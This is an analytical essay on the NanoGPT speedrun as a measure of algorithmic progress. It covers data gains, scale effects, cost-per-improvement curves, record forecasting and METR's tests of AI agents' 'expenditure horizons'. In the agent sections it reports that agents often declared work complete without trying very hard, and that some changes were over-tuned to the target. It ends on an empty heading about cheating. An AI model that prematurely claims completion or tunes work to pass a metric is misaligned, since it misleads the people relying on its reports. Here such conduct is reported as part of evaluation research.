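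Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of the gains came from better data. Developers moved from lightly filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, and spent large sums on it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining old and new model recipes with old and new datasets. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a far larger one filtered by a trained classifier. Better data contributed more than better models, though they warn against simply concluding that the model work mattered little.

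The size of the data effect depends on which datasets are compared. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study that claims a tenfold saving for its own new dataset but finds most older web datasets within a factor of three of one another. They also note that prediction loss is hard to compare between datasets because some text is easier to predict. Test scores avoid this problem but favor training text that resembles the test.

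The speedrun shows that people can improve training a great deal without changing the data, which counts against the strongest version of the data argument. But it does not show how much they could have gained in the same hours by choosing better text.

### Gains that grow with computation

The other explanation for fast measured progress is that some improvements save more as training runs get larger. Such gains may barely show up in a small contest. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them by trying to account for the 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023 estimated by Ho and colleagues in 2024.

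The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time. Each changed a small modern model's activation function, way of encoding word positions, normalisation, learning-rate schedule or optimizer, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the changes increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from moving from older networks to the Transformer, gives a total of 21.7-fold. When the researchers made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold because some of the improvements overlapped. The speedrun avoids this overestimate because each entry must improve on a program that already contains the earlier changes.

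Published estimates for three things the experiments left out (better data, better tokenizers, and designs that use only part of the model for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of 290 unexplained, so the researchers tested whether the gains changed with scale.

Researchers trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By contrast, removing four improvements made since 2017 hardly changed how performance scaled, so those improvements saved about the same fraction of computation at every size tested.

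The researchers then extrapolated to the largest typical training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The 3.7 reflects a correction that developers adopted in 2022, when they learned they had been making large models too big for the amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and this correction together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total, but only about 72% of the original 22,000, which includes an unexplained factor of 6.5.

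The experiments support the direction of this result better than its exact size. The largest model had less than a quarter of the speedrun model's parameters, and the extrapolation covers at least four orders of magnitude of computation. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would therefore change the 352 a lot. The two innovations still made up most of the explained gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. LSTMs might also have scaled better if people had tuned them for as many years as Transformers.

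If gains grow with scale, the measured yearly rate of progress can be high even when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one grows as C^α, where C is training computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold yearly growth in C for notable models, so the measured advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^α a year. If α is 0.35, the advantage grows by about 63% a year, the rate they calculate for a series of modern models compared with an LSTM. Compared with a standard Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage and therefore shows no yearly progress.

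The speedrun largely escapes this ambiguity, because its reference program and its target stay the same. For the same reason, it misses much of what drove the large historical totals. Its baseline was already a Transformer, and its entrants do not use larger training budgets as the years pass. One would expect slower progress at this scale than among the largest models, and the estimates do rise with computation:

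| Training computation | Estimated gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20 | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360 | 2.1 |

The middle row comes from Gundlach's article on the speedrun and is almost identical to the 1.6-fold a year he gets from the contest itself. He is right to call the match suspiciously close, because much of the 155-fold gain came from the move to the Transformer, before GPT-2 existed. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, his experiments imply a total gain of only 2.85-fold, compared with 6.8-fold at the speedrun's rate. He thinks that over-optimisation for the contest and methods that do not scale explain part of the gap, but also that his experiments probably missed some innovations.

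### Whether the speedrun's gains carry over to large models

The best direct evidence that the gains transfer to larger models comes from the medium track, whose model has 2.8 times as many parameters as the main track's. Jordan's scaled-up recipe made training there 12 times as fast, at a point when main-track training had become 14 to 15 times as fast. More than 90% of the gain, measured in log points, therefore carried over. In his earlier test at 1.5 billion parameters, about 70 to 75% did.

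The lower share at the larger size might mean that the gains fade with scale, but the two tests used different recipes and measures of success. Both tests also used models far smaller than large models can be. A model with 100 billion parameters is about 800 times the size of the speedrun's, and large models often have a different architecture. Both tests also came before the small adjustments behind many of the later records.

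Muon is stronger evidence, because the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 chose it for much larger models. Beren also lists it as one sign that real algorithmic progress was picking up in 2025. In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of one older optimizer over another stayed roughly constant with scale, so it is plausible that a better optimizer would keep its advantage too. Adoption shows that Muon was worth using, but it doesn't show that Muon saved as much computation in those models as it did on the speedrun. Even with its two follow-up records, Muon accounts for only about 14% of the contest's gain, measured in log points.

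Many of the imported techniques, such as rotary embeddings, are known to work in large models because entrants took them from there. Their share of the speedrun's gain is the safest to generalise from. The later inventions are the best evidence of how quickly people discover new techniques, but most have no published test at large scale.

A trick can be legitimate even if it works at only one scale. A learning-rate schedule tuned for 1,400 steps may be exactly right for the speedrun but useless for a run of a million steps. In the comments on Larry Dial's *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one reader compared the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli* and doubted that it would do much for large-scale training. The comparison fits many of the late records well, but it fits Muon badly.

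The speedrun can also miss good ideas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes experiments on small GPT-2-style models that separated methods expected to help at every size from those expected to help mainly at large ones. The general methods together gave up to a 3.5-fold saving. The large-model methods made the smallest models worse and caught up with the baseline only as the models grew. A method like that would lose time on the speedrun and never become a record.

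Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs when it processes text. The method offers little benefit to small models, for which memory is not a serious constraint, but as models grew, it became important enough for several developers to adopt it. The speedrun's record list may therefore overstate the value of some methods for large models and omit others altogether.

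### Costlier experiments and missing stages

Even if every speedrun gain carried over to larger runs, finding those gains at the larger scale would cost far more. Karpathy's figures imply a price of about $24 an hour for eight H100s, so a speedrun attempt of 1.43 minutes costs about 57 cents. At the same price per operation, a run with a million times the computation would cost about $570,000. Dial suggests expecting twenty bad ideas for each good one, and testing those twenty at that scale would cost more than $11 million. By comparison, the labour behind an average speedrun record costs about $3,100.

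Developers avoid most of this expense by trying ideas on small models first. This works well for improvements that save the same fraction of compute at every size, but can mislead for others. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one would need to test such a method at many sizes to learn how its benefit changes. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

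METR accepts that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars to see how a new training method affects the largest models. It expects some other kinds of AI research to remain cheap to check, including improvements to how finished models run. A cost curve at large scale would have to include computation as well as wages on its horizontal axis. Leaving computation out of the speedrun's curve changes the cost by only 7 to 10%, but at a large company it could exclude most of the cost.

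The speedrun also ends once the model predicts ordinary text well enough, so it leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through a problem. Byrnes lists several advances that an efficiency figure cannot measure, such as the ability to handle images. He puts methods for processing long documents in a separate category, and considers them very important but hard to quantify.

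Some components have benefits that do not show up in a short run. Gundlach and colleagues note that certain normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules save little computation but make training more stable. A speedrun entrant whose run fails loses less than a dollar and can start again. But a company's run may become unstable after months of training, and the company would gladly accept a slower method to prevent that.

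## Extrapolating the curve, and the record drops of 2026

A cost curve becomes a forecast once someone supplies the future hours of work. At 16 hours per log point, H more hours should change the record time from T₀ to:

T = T₀ × e^(−H/1,600)

METR's data end in April 2026, when the record was about 82 seconds, so later times are a fair test of the curve. If people kept working at the average rate since January 2025, about 1,070 hours a year, the formula gives 59 seconds by late October. Another half year as productive as the one before April would give 48 seconds. In late October, an aggregator site reported 6.7 seconds.

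Such a forecast needs a stable slope, unchanged rules and a forecast of effort. Errors in METR's hour estimates cancel here, as they do in the yearly rates, if the forecaster measures future effort in the same way. Predicting how many people will contribute is harder. Nobody could have predicted from the curve that the pace of new records would almost triple in October 2025.

### Forecasting the size of the next record

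The most thorough attempt to forecast record times leaves effort out altogether. Erdil and Sevilla studied video-game speedruns, in which players compete to finish a game as fast as possible under agreed rules. They took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept every category of run with at least 50 world records, which gave 25 categories and 1,731 records. Their model predicts how much the next record will improve on the current one:

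ln(R_t / R_{t+1}) = a × t^b × random factor

R_t is the time of the t-th record, so the left side is the gain in log terms. The exponent b sets how fast gains shrink as records accumulate (it is not the difficulty exponent β, which relates effort to efficiency). Each category has its own a and b, but these are assumed to come from a common distribution, so records from other games can help estimate the values for a game with few records.

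When the curve is fitted to the first 50 records in each category, b averages −0.93 and a is about 0.083. A typical first improvement is then about 8 log points, the tenth is 1 and the fiftieth is 0.2.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to only the first ten records in each category and predicted the other 1,481 improvements. They compared it with a forecast of no improvement, a moving average of recent gains, and a version of the same formula fitted to each category separately. The last two had an advantage because they used every record up to the one being predicted.

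They then applied the idea to machine learning, using 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. These benchmarks measure error rates between 0 and 100%, so they replaced the logarithm of time with the logarithm of the odds of an error. On that scale, a fall in the error rate from 20% to 11% is about the same size as one from 2% to 1%. They fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least four results, holding back the last improvement on each for testing.

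| Forecast | Speedruns: average error | Speedruns: error weighted to large misses | Benchmarks: average error | Benchmarks: error weighted to large misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.77% | 3.33% | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Moving average | 0.68% | 3.32% | | |
| Power law, each category alone | 0.62% | 3.22% | | |
| Power law, shared information | 0.59% | 3.20% | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay, shared information | | | 10.8% | 17.3% |

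For speedruns, the shared power law cut the average error by 23% compared with assuming no improvement, but it cut the measure that emphasises large misses by only 4%, because both models have large errors on the same few very large records. The 4% reduction is still highly statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵) because the power law did better on nearly every record. The power law's lead over the moving average is not significant (p = 0.15).

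Predicting the record on a given date also requires predicting when improvements will come. Erdil and Sevilla used the past times between records in each category to simulate future ones, and combined these with the model of improvement sizes. For forecasts eight weeks ahead, the weighted error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for assuming no change.

The improvement over the baseline was larger on the machine-learning benchmarks, a 37% cut in the average error, but the series were too short to establish the shape of the decline. The longest had only 13 improvements, and the average series used in the fit had fewer than four. The candidate curves look alike over so short a span. A power law with the fitted exponent of −0.57 gives relative gains of 1, 0.67, 0.53 and 0.45 for the first four improvements, while an exponential decay with the same start and end gives 1, 0.77, 0.59 and 0.45. Random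 variation typically multiplies or divides a gain by nearly three, which hides such small differences. But by the fiftieth improvement, the power law predicts gains a tenth the size of the first, while the exponential predicts about two millionths.

The exponent also determines whether records approach a floor. If b is below −1, the gains shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the record can never fall below a certain time. For speedruns, the fit to the first ten records gives an average b of −1.30. In a typical category, ignoring random variation, that implies a permanent floor at 64% of the first record time. But the fit to fifty records gives an average b of −0.93, which implies no floor.

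Erdil and Sevilla are cautious about why the power law holds. One possibility is that a popular game starts with far more effort than its difficulty calls for, so the easy gains come quickly. The Jones equation, which METR also uses, can produce that pattern, but fitting it directly to the speedrun data gave poor results. The equation may still hold for NanoGPT, where contestants improve a program rather than their own play, but the poor fit is a reason not to assume it does.

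Erdil and Sevilla also reject the simplest theory of records, in which people draw attempts at random from a fixed distribution. Beating a result in the top 10% takes about ten attempts. The new record will lie around the top 5%, so beating it takes about twenty. The gaps between records should therefore grow exponentially, but the actual gaps stay constant or grow slowly. The theory can be made to fit by supposing, as Charles Jones did in 2021, that each new idea can be combined with all the old ones, so that the number of possible attempts also grows very rapidly. Erdil and Sevilla object that a theory with a freely chosen rate of attempts can fit any series of records. The same objection applies to a cost curve if someone adjusts its hours afterwards to explain a surprise.

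Gains from successive NanoGPT records have shrunk less than they usually do in video games. With the video-game exponent of −0.93, the average gain for records 41 to 82 should have been about half that for records 19 to 41, or around 0.7 log points, but it was 1.3. The machine-learning exponent would give about 1.0, though it describes error rates rather than times. Up to April 2026, then, assuming a steady slope gave better predictions than assuming the usual decline in gains.

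### The plateau of 2025

In the three months after July 2025, the record fell by another 20%, to 2 minutes 20 seconds. An observer that July would have had good reason to predict very little further progress, because the record had fallen 15-fold in about eight months and then stayed near three minutes for half a year. One commenter on Larry Dial's account of the period said the contest had seemed saturated.

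Many small changes, rather than a single discovery, ended the plateau. The sixteen that Dial lists in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* saved an estimated 0.5 to 4 seconds each. The two largest were a better schedule for how far back attention reaches and a scheme that updates some parameters only on every other step. Each saved an estimated 4 seconds, or about 2% of a three-minute run.

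The cost curve fits this episode well if the effort is known. Fourteen records between late August and late October, at the later average of about 1.5 log points each, should have brought 21 log points, and the 20% cut is equal to 22. This agreement is partly circular, since most of the records used to calculate the average come from those months. Still, it suggests that a forecast made in July would have misjudged how much effort people would put in, rather than how much their ideas would yield.

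### Times since April 2026

Progress after April began slowly. On 11 June, a post by Wang (2026) reported that the organisation Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. That is a gain of 3.0 log points, more than twice the average, and at METR's rate of hours per log point it would take about 47 hours of human work. Even with this improvement, the total gain since April was only 5.6 log points, about half of what the previous half year's pace would have produced.

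By autumn the time had fallen to 39.9 seconds, and a later run took 6.7 seconds. Both figures come from the aggregator site rather than the contest's own record table, so they are less certain than the earlier times. It matters a great deal whether the maintainer accepted the 6.7-second run.

The table compares these times with two versions of the curve. One assumes a constant 16 hours per log point. The other is a power law that passes through the same points at the elbow and in April 2026, with a returns parameter of 0.52 and effort counted from the start of the contest.

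| Time | Gain since April (log points) | Hours at constant cost | Hours on the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.8 s (April) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 79.7 s (before 11 June) | 2.6 | 42 | 85 |
| 77.34 s (June) | 5.6 | 90 | 190 |
| 39.9 s (autumn) | 72 | 1,150 | 5,000 |
| 6.7 s (reported, late October) | 250 | 4,000 | 200,000 |

The fall to 39.9 seconds is compatible with constant cost, which implies 1,150 hours of work. That is less than 40% more than the 840 or so hours that records 41 to 82 took over half a year by METR's method. The power law implies 5,000 hours, or about five people working full time for six months on what has mostly been a hobby. Unless effort rose that much, the fall is further evidence against the power law, which METR had expected to be the better description over a wide range.

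It is less clear whether the fall from 77.34 to 39.9 seconds, or 66 log points, came from more frequent records or larger ones. If the gains were of the usual size, entrants must have set about 50 records in under twenty weeks, or one every two to three days, compared with one every four or five days before. If a few unusually large gains produced the fall, the match with constant cost is partly luck.

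The last step does not fit either version. From 39.9 to 6.7 seconds is a factor of 6.0, or 178 log points, as much as the contest gained in its first five months or so. At a constant number of hours per log point, it should take about 2,850 hours. That is $446,000 at METR's rounded price of $2,500 per log point, or about $430,000 at the $150 hourly wage. METR estimates that the contest's entire history up to April took 1,650 hours.

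If the whole fall from 81.8 to 6.7 seconds required 4,000 hours of work, nearly four people would have had to work full time for about six months. Since January 2025, the effort spent on the contest had been equivalent to about half a person working full time. A company could easily hire four people, so this is possible, but effort would have had to rise five- to eightfold in just the period being forecast. The power law's estimate of 200,000 hours, or a hundred person-years, is too high to be credible.

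### N-gram hints

The late-October entry reportedly used retrieval-based n-gram hints. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, such as a pair or a triple. A program can record which tokens followed each n-gram in a text and, when the same n-gram appears again, give those tokens to the model as a hint about what comes next. Language models built on n-gram counts are decades older than neural ones.

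This might help in a very short run. A network with random parameters needs many small adjustments to learn that "New" often precedes "York", whereas a table stores that after one reading, so the network can train on what the table gets wrong. Counting also takes much less compute than training, so the program could process far more text per second.

Earlier records had already moved in this direction. One of the sixteen changes of 2025, a "smear module" that saved 1.5 seconds, mixes a little of the previous token's representation into the current one. Several attention heads had been doing nothing except looking one token back, which took more computation to get the same information. Record 62 went further. According to METR, it hashed each pair of adjacent tokens to find an entry in a table, then added the stored values to the model's state at every layer. It combined a hashing method from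 2017 with ideas from Engram, a lookup memory designed by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A simple calculation suggests that the model got most of its information about which words follow which from the hints, not from ordinary training. In October 2025 the speedrun processed 0.73 billion tokens in about 141 seconds, or 5.2 million a second. At that speed, 6.7 seconds is enough for only 35 million tokens, which is a twentieth of what the network needed a year earlier and about a third of the text available to Slowrun entrants. Later records probably processed tokens faster, but hardly twenty times faster.

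### A large idea, a different contest or cheaper research

If the program built its table from the permitted training text while the clock was running, the entry is a legitimate and very large improvement, because the rules fix the data and the target and leave nearly everything else open. The older wording would probably have allowed it too. A copy of an earlier project page on Ecosyste.ms describes the task as training a model with 124 million *active* parameters, and a lookup uses only a few of a table's entries for each token, however large the table is.

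On this reading, the curve failed because its slope came from a period without a comparable idea. If one record in 82 brings a gain of 178 log points, that record alone adds 2.2 log points to the average gain per record, more than the 1.3 that ordinary records have averaged since January 2025. An average that a single record can more than double is a poor basis for a forecast, even if it had looked steady until then.

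Erdil and Sevilla's model does not account for surprises on this scale. About 2% of its forecasts miss by a factor of 7 or more. If the drop from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds was a single record, it was more than 100 times the usual gain, or around five standard deviations under the model. Erdil and Sevilla note that some speedruns switch suddenly from slow to fast progress, but they leave these breaks out of the model because only a few of their 25 series contain one. That is too few to estimate how often such breaks occur.

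The price of $2,500 per log point may also be the wrong one to apply, because it describes the period after entrants had used up the obvious imports. N-gram counting is an old technique, so the price before record 19, about $190 per log point, may fit better. At that price, 178 log points cost $34,000, or some 220 hours of work, which a few people could easily have put in. The elbow in the curve would then mark only the point where entrants ran out of cheap imports they had thought to try.

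The second reading is that the entry changed what the contest measures. Whether it did depends mostly on two details. One is whether the 6.7 seconds includes building the table. If the program built it beforehand, the time leaves out part of the training, as it would for a run that started from a pretrained model. The other is whether the program adds to the table as it reads the held-out text. If it does, it could meet the target partly by learning from the test itself, and its loss would not be comparable with that of earlier records. Video-game speedrunners handle such disputes by putting runs with different constraints in separate categories. Jordan did something similar in January 2025 when he kept the run with a better tokenizer off the official list.

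An entry can also obey every rule and still be weak evidence about larger models. If the hints save a fixed share of training, they would save 83% of a long run too. But if they replace a fixed amount of early learning, about 33 seconds' worth, they would save less than 0.1% of a run a thousand times as long. The second seems closer to the truth for common word pairs, which any large model learns almost at once. Rare names and phrases take longer to learn, and DeepSeek's interest in lookup memory suggests that storing those separately has some benefit.

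The remaining explanation is that AI has reduced the human effort research takes, and there is some direct evidence for it. Wang credited the June improvement to "AI-for-AI work". Earlier, an agent called Station found that the compiled code was silently ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. If AI systems do most of the searching, the human hours per log point can fall steeply even if ideas are no easier to find.

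But if agents reduce the human effort that research takes, we should see many more records of ordinary size, since the agents are trying the same sorts of change more often. That differs from what happened in October. METR found the four agent-assisted records up to April shallow or moderate, much like recent human ones. Prime Intellect reported in May that agents on the optimizer track were good at tuning and combining methods but depended on human records for new ideas. Newer models did better in the 153 runs of Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, but the optimizer track leaves no room for a change like n-gram hints. AI help is therefore a more natural explanation for the fall to 39.9 seconds than for the fall to 6.7.

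The most likely explanation combines these. Faster searching, by people or agents, could have halved the record time between April and autumn at roughly the expected effort per log point. The further sixfold drop probably came from a different kind of method, and it was so large in great part because the model is small and the run is short. The constant-effort curve has passed its first test reasonably well if the maintainer excludes that drop, but if he accepts it, the curve was wrong by a factor of about seven, using the more generous forecast of 48 seconds.

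### Fixed overheads

Even if the time of 6.7 seconds were accepted, there would be less room for further progress than appears on a logarithmic scale. Fixed tasks such as loading data hardly mattered in a 45-minute run, but they take just as long when the learning gets faster, so they make up a larger share of a shorter run.

The autumn time of 39.9 seconds rules out a floor of 40 seconds. If the 6.7-second time stands, it also rules out a floor of 10 seconds, unless the new method avoids work that every earlier run had to do.

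If 3 seconds of a run are unavoidable, the effort needed per log point rises by only 4% at 82 seconds, which is too little to detect. At 6.7 seconds it rises by 81%, and at most another 80 log points of improvement are possible. With a floor of 1 second, the increase at 6.7 seconds would be 18%, and 190 log points would remain. The slope fitted to runs of one to three minutes cannot distinguish these cases, so it is almost no help in predicting the effort needed for the next halving.

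Small rules also matter more as runs get shorter. The end of untimed training steps in early 2025 added 0.85 seconds to the run, which was then about half a log point. Adding the same 0.85 seconds to a run of 5.85 seconds would lengthen it by 14 log points, more than ten ordinary records combined. Moving a little preparation into or out of the timed period could then change the time by as much as months of research.

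Counting training operations or tokens would avoid the overheads, and both become better measures of learning than time as runs get shorter. However, neither handles retrieval well. A lookup takes very few arithmetic operations, so counting operations would show an even larger gain than measuring training time. A count of training tokens would depend on whether it included the text that the program only read into its table.

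## Using the human curve to measure AI agents

The human cost curve is also a standard for judging AI agents, systems that plan, write code and run experiments without step-by-step human direction. Suppose an agent finds a way to make training 1% faster. If people need about $2,500 of labour to achieve the same gain, the agent's work is good value at $500 but not at $10,000.

### Where the two curves cross

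METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. On a graph of improvement against money spent, both curves start at the same point because the agent and the people begin with the same program. The human line rises at a steady slope, while the agent's curve rises more steeply at first and then flattens, so the two eventually meet again at the horizon. A team that has to choose one or the other would get more improvement from the agent if its budget is below the horizon, and from people if it is above.

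Suppose the agent gains 1% for its first $500 and then stops improving. The human line reaches 1% at $2,500, so the agent's horizon is $2,500, even though it made no progress after $500. Once an agent has stalled, its horizon is its total gain multiplied by the human price per 1%. An agent that stops at 1.5% therefore has a horizon of $3,750, even if that gain cost nothing.

The curves crossed this way in an earlier experiment, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), which compared 61 human experts with agents from 2024 on seven research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours combined separate attempts by different people, so that result shows the value of more attempts, not of one person working longer.

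The two curves may not cross. An agent that never gets ahead of the human line has a horizon of zero. If the agent stays ahead at every budget, there is no horizon to report, and METR suggests reporting the agent's cost per 1% instead. By many definitions, agents that reached this point across all leading AI research would have automated it. In practice, an agent's curve rises in steps, so it can cross the human line more than once, and the horizon then depends on which crossing the analyst chooses.

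### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the crossing by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. An agent picks faster for the same money but can reach only the low ones, which are the improvements that happen to be easy for an agent. The share of apples still on the tree is:

remaining = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

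Here λ is the share of apples that the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples per dollar. The term starting with λ covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the other term covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

As an example, let λ be 0.4, and let r_H be 0.05 and r_A be 0.5 per $1,000 spent, so that the agent picks low apples ten times as fast as people do. The table shows the share of apples picked when all the money goes to either people or the agent.

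| Money spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16% | 5% |
| $2,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $4,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 63% |

Each $1,000 spent on the agent picks 39% of the low apples that are left, so its gains shrink quickly and their total can never exceed 40% of the tree. People pick only about 5% of the remaining apples per $1,000, but they can pick from the whole tree. The two curves cross at about $10,100.

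The table also shows why two agent runs achieve less than two people. One $10,000 run picks 39.7% of the apples, and a second run continuing from there raises the total to only 40.0%, because it goes after the same low apples. Doubling the money spent on people raises their total from 39% to 63%.

A team that can use both should switch to people well before the curves cross, as soon as another dollar brings the same gain from either. In the model this happens when spending on the agent reaches:

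x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

With the example's values, that is $2,000 × ln 6, or about $3,580. By then the agent has picked a third of the apples. Human labour would have cost about $8,110 for the same work, so the agent saves about $4,500. METR calls this amount the cost saving and considers it somewhat closer to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon is, but harder to estimate.

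The human line keeps its slope after the agent has finished. This is easier to see if we rewrite the equation as a product:

remaining = e^(−r_H x_H) × [λ e^(−r_A x_A) + 1 − λ]

Spending on people changes only the part before the brackets. Another $1,000 of human labour removes about 5% of the remaining apples, whether or not an agent has already worked on the problem. On a logarithmic scale, the agent shifts the human line down once without changing its slope. If training time is proportional to the apples remaining, the model also gives the constant human cost per log point that METR found on the speedrun after January 2025.

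By the same reasoning, an agent's percentage gain should depend on how much earlier agents have done, but not on how much people have. This is harder to believe, because the model assumes that people pick high and low apples at the same rate, when they probably take the low ones first too. Karpathy's *autoresearch* experiment of March 2026 gives some reason for doubt. Cunningham and Shetty report that an agent spent about two days trying roughly 700 changes to a small training program and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. METR's agents later gained far less on the speedrun, which dozens of people had already tuned. The two programs differ in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that the speedrun's contributors had already taken most of the low apples.

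Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge other simplifications. People can direct their search instead of finding apples at random, and a human discovery can create new work for agents. Muon, for example, brought several new settings for an agent to tune. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments.

### METR's runs from record 78

In July 2026 METR reported one long run for each of six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Each agent started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. It had continuous access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model fees and the GPUs for its experiments. The agents often declared the work complete without trying very hard, so METR's software prompted them to continue.

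An agent that tries hundreds of variants will get some good results by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650. Suppose that none of them helped and that the agent tested each with eight runs. The average loss over eight runs has a standard error of about 0.0005, by the Yale students' estimate of the noise. The luckiest of the 650 variants would then look better than it is by about three standard errors, equivalent to about 0.7 seconds, or 0.8% of the training time.

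METR therefore took every version that an agent had reported as an improvement, along with the three best intermediate versions for every $500 spent, and reran each at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5's final program was about 1% faster than record 78, and Opus 4.8's was about 1.5% faster, which is roughly the gain from one ordinary human record.

At $2,500 per 1%, the estimated horizons ranged from zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. The other models with real gains had horizons of at least $600. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work, or just under three working days. In April, Cunningham and Shetty had suggested longer horizons for agents on optimisation problems in general, about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

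Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks that the agents used their GPUs inefficiently and that better software would cut the cost a lot. Cheaper experiments would shift an agent's curve to the left but wouldn't raise it. Even if Opus 4.8 had made its 1.5% gain for free, its horizon would have been only 14% longer, at $3,750. The inefficiency matters more to anyone paying for the whole run. A 1.5% gain from a full $10,000 run costs about $6,700 per 1%, more than two and a half times the human price.

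### What the agents found

Most of the agents' changes were to settings. Opus 4.8's best idea was to cut 60 steps from the training schedule and give a larger share of the remaining steps to the final stage, in which the model reads longer passages. METR estimated that this saved 0.6 to 0.8%. GPT-5.5 measured how long each step took, found that loading data was slow, and rewrote the data-loading code, saving about 0.4%. The contest's maintainer called this rewrite the "coolest one" of the batch.

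He reviewed ten changes and considered three good and four acceptable but less general. He would reject the other three. One of those prevented occasional memory failures but had no effect on speed, and the other two were tuned too closely to the exact target. The estimates for the individual changes add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This is more than the reruns confirmed for the final programs, so some of the changes must overlap, or part of their apparent gain must be noise.

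METR estimates that changes the maintainer would accept account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes, the gains are about 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost people about $2,250 and $1,250 to match. These figures are a better guide to what the agents would have contributed to the contest, although a company training one particular model might keep a change that works only for that model.

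The four records that the leaderboard itself credits to agents are similar in size. In one, according to Cunningham and Shetty, a system from the company Hiverge replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%. In another, an agent called Locus combined two GPU operations so the chip no longer had to write out the intermediate results, for a gain of about 0.9%. At $2,500 per 1%, these gains are worth about $3,000 and $2,250. We can't calculate a horizon from them because nobody has published what the agents cost or how many attempts failed, and companies have little reason to announce failures.

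These records also affect METR's test. Record 78 includes the work of earlier agents, such as record 72, so some of the easy improvements had been made before the runs began. In the apple-picking model, this shortens the horizon of every later agent. An agent of the same ability would probably have done better on a program that only people had worked on.

### How much the horizon depends on the human price

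Because the human price is so uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons for prices of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%. The table also shows the agent's gain at each crossing, which is the horizon divided by the price.

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 gain | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
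| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The agents' curves became very flat. GPT-5.5 reached 0.92% after $2,300, and another $7,100 added only 0.02 percentage points. When the curve is this flat, the horizon rises almost in proportion to the assumed human price, so most of the difference between $3,300 and $14,400 comes from that assumption.

The $14,400 is also more than the agent's budget. METR didn't test Opus 4.8 with that much money, so the figure depends on the assumption that its curve stays at about 1.44% beyond the end of the run. If the agent would have improved further, the true horizon at that price is longer.

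The two models swap places in the cheapest case, though METR describes the order as "roughly preserved" across the three prices. The swap probably means little, because the difference between 0.12% and 0.16% is about 0.03 seconds, about the same as the timing noise that remains after 40 reruns.

METR also argues that the efficiency gain at the crossing is less sensitive to the human price than the horizon is. The table supports this, but the gain is stable only when the price rises. When the price falls from $2,500 to $1,000, Opus 4.8's gain at the crossing falls by a factor of 11 and its horizon by about 27. A low human price moves the crossing to the start of the agent's run.

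The earlier estimates of 1,040 to 3,900 human hours give a price of about $1,600 to $5,900 per 1%. Opus 4.8's horizon would be at most about $2,100 at the lower price and around $8,000 at the higher one. A reader who doubts the $2,500 can still use the agent's gain of 1.5%, which doesn't depend on estimates of human labour.

### Remembered answers and attempts to cheat

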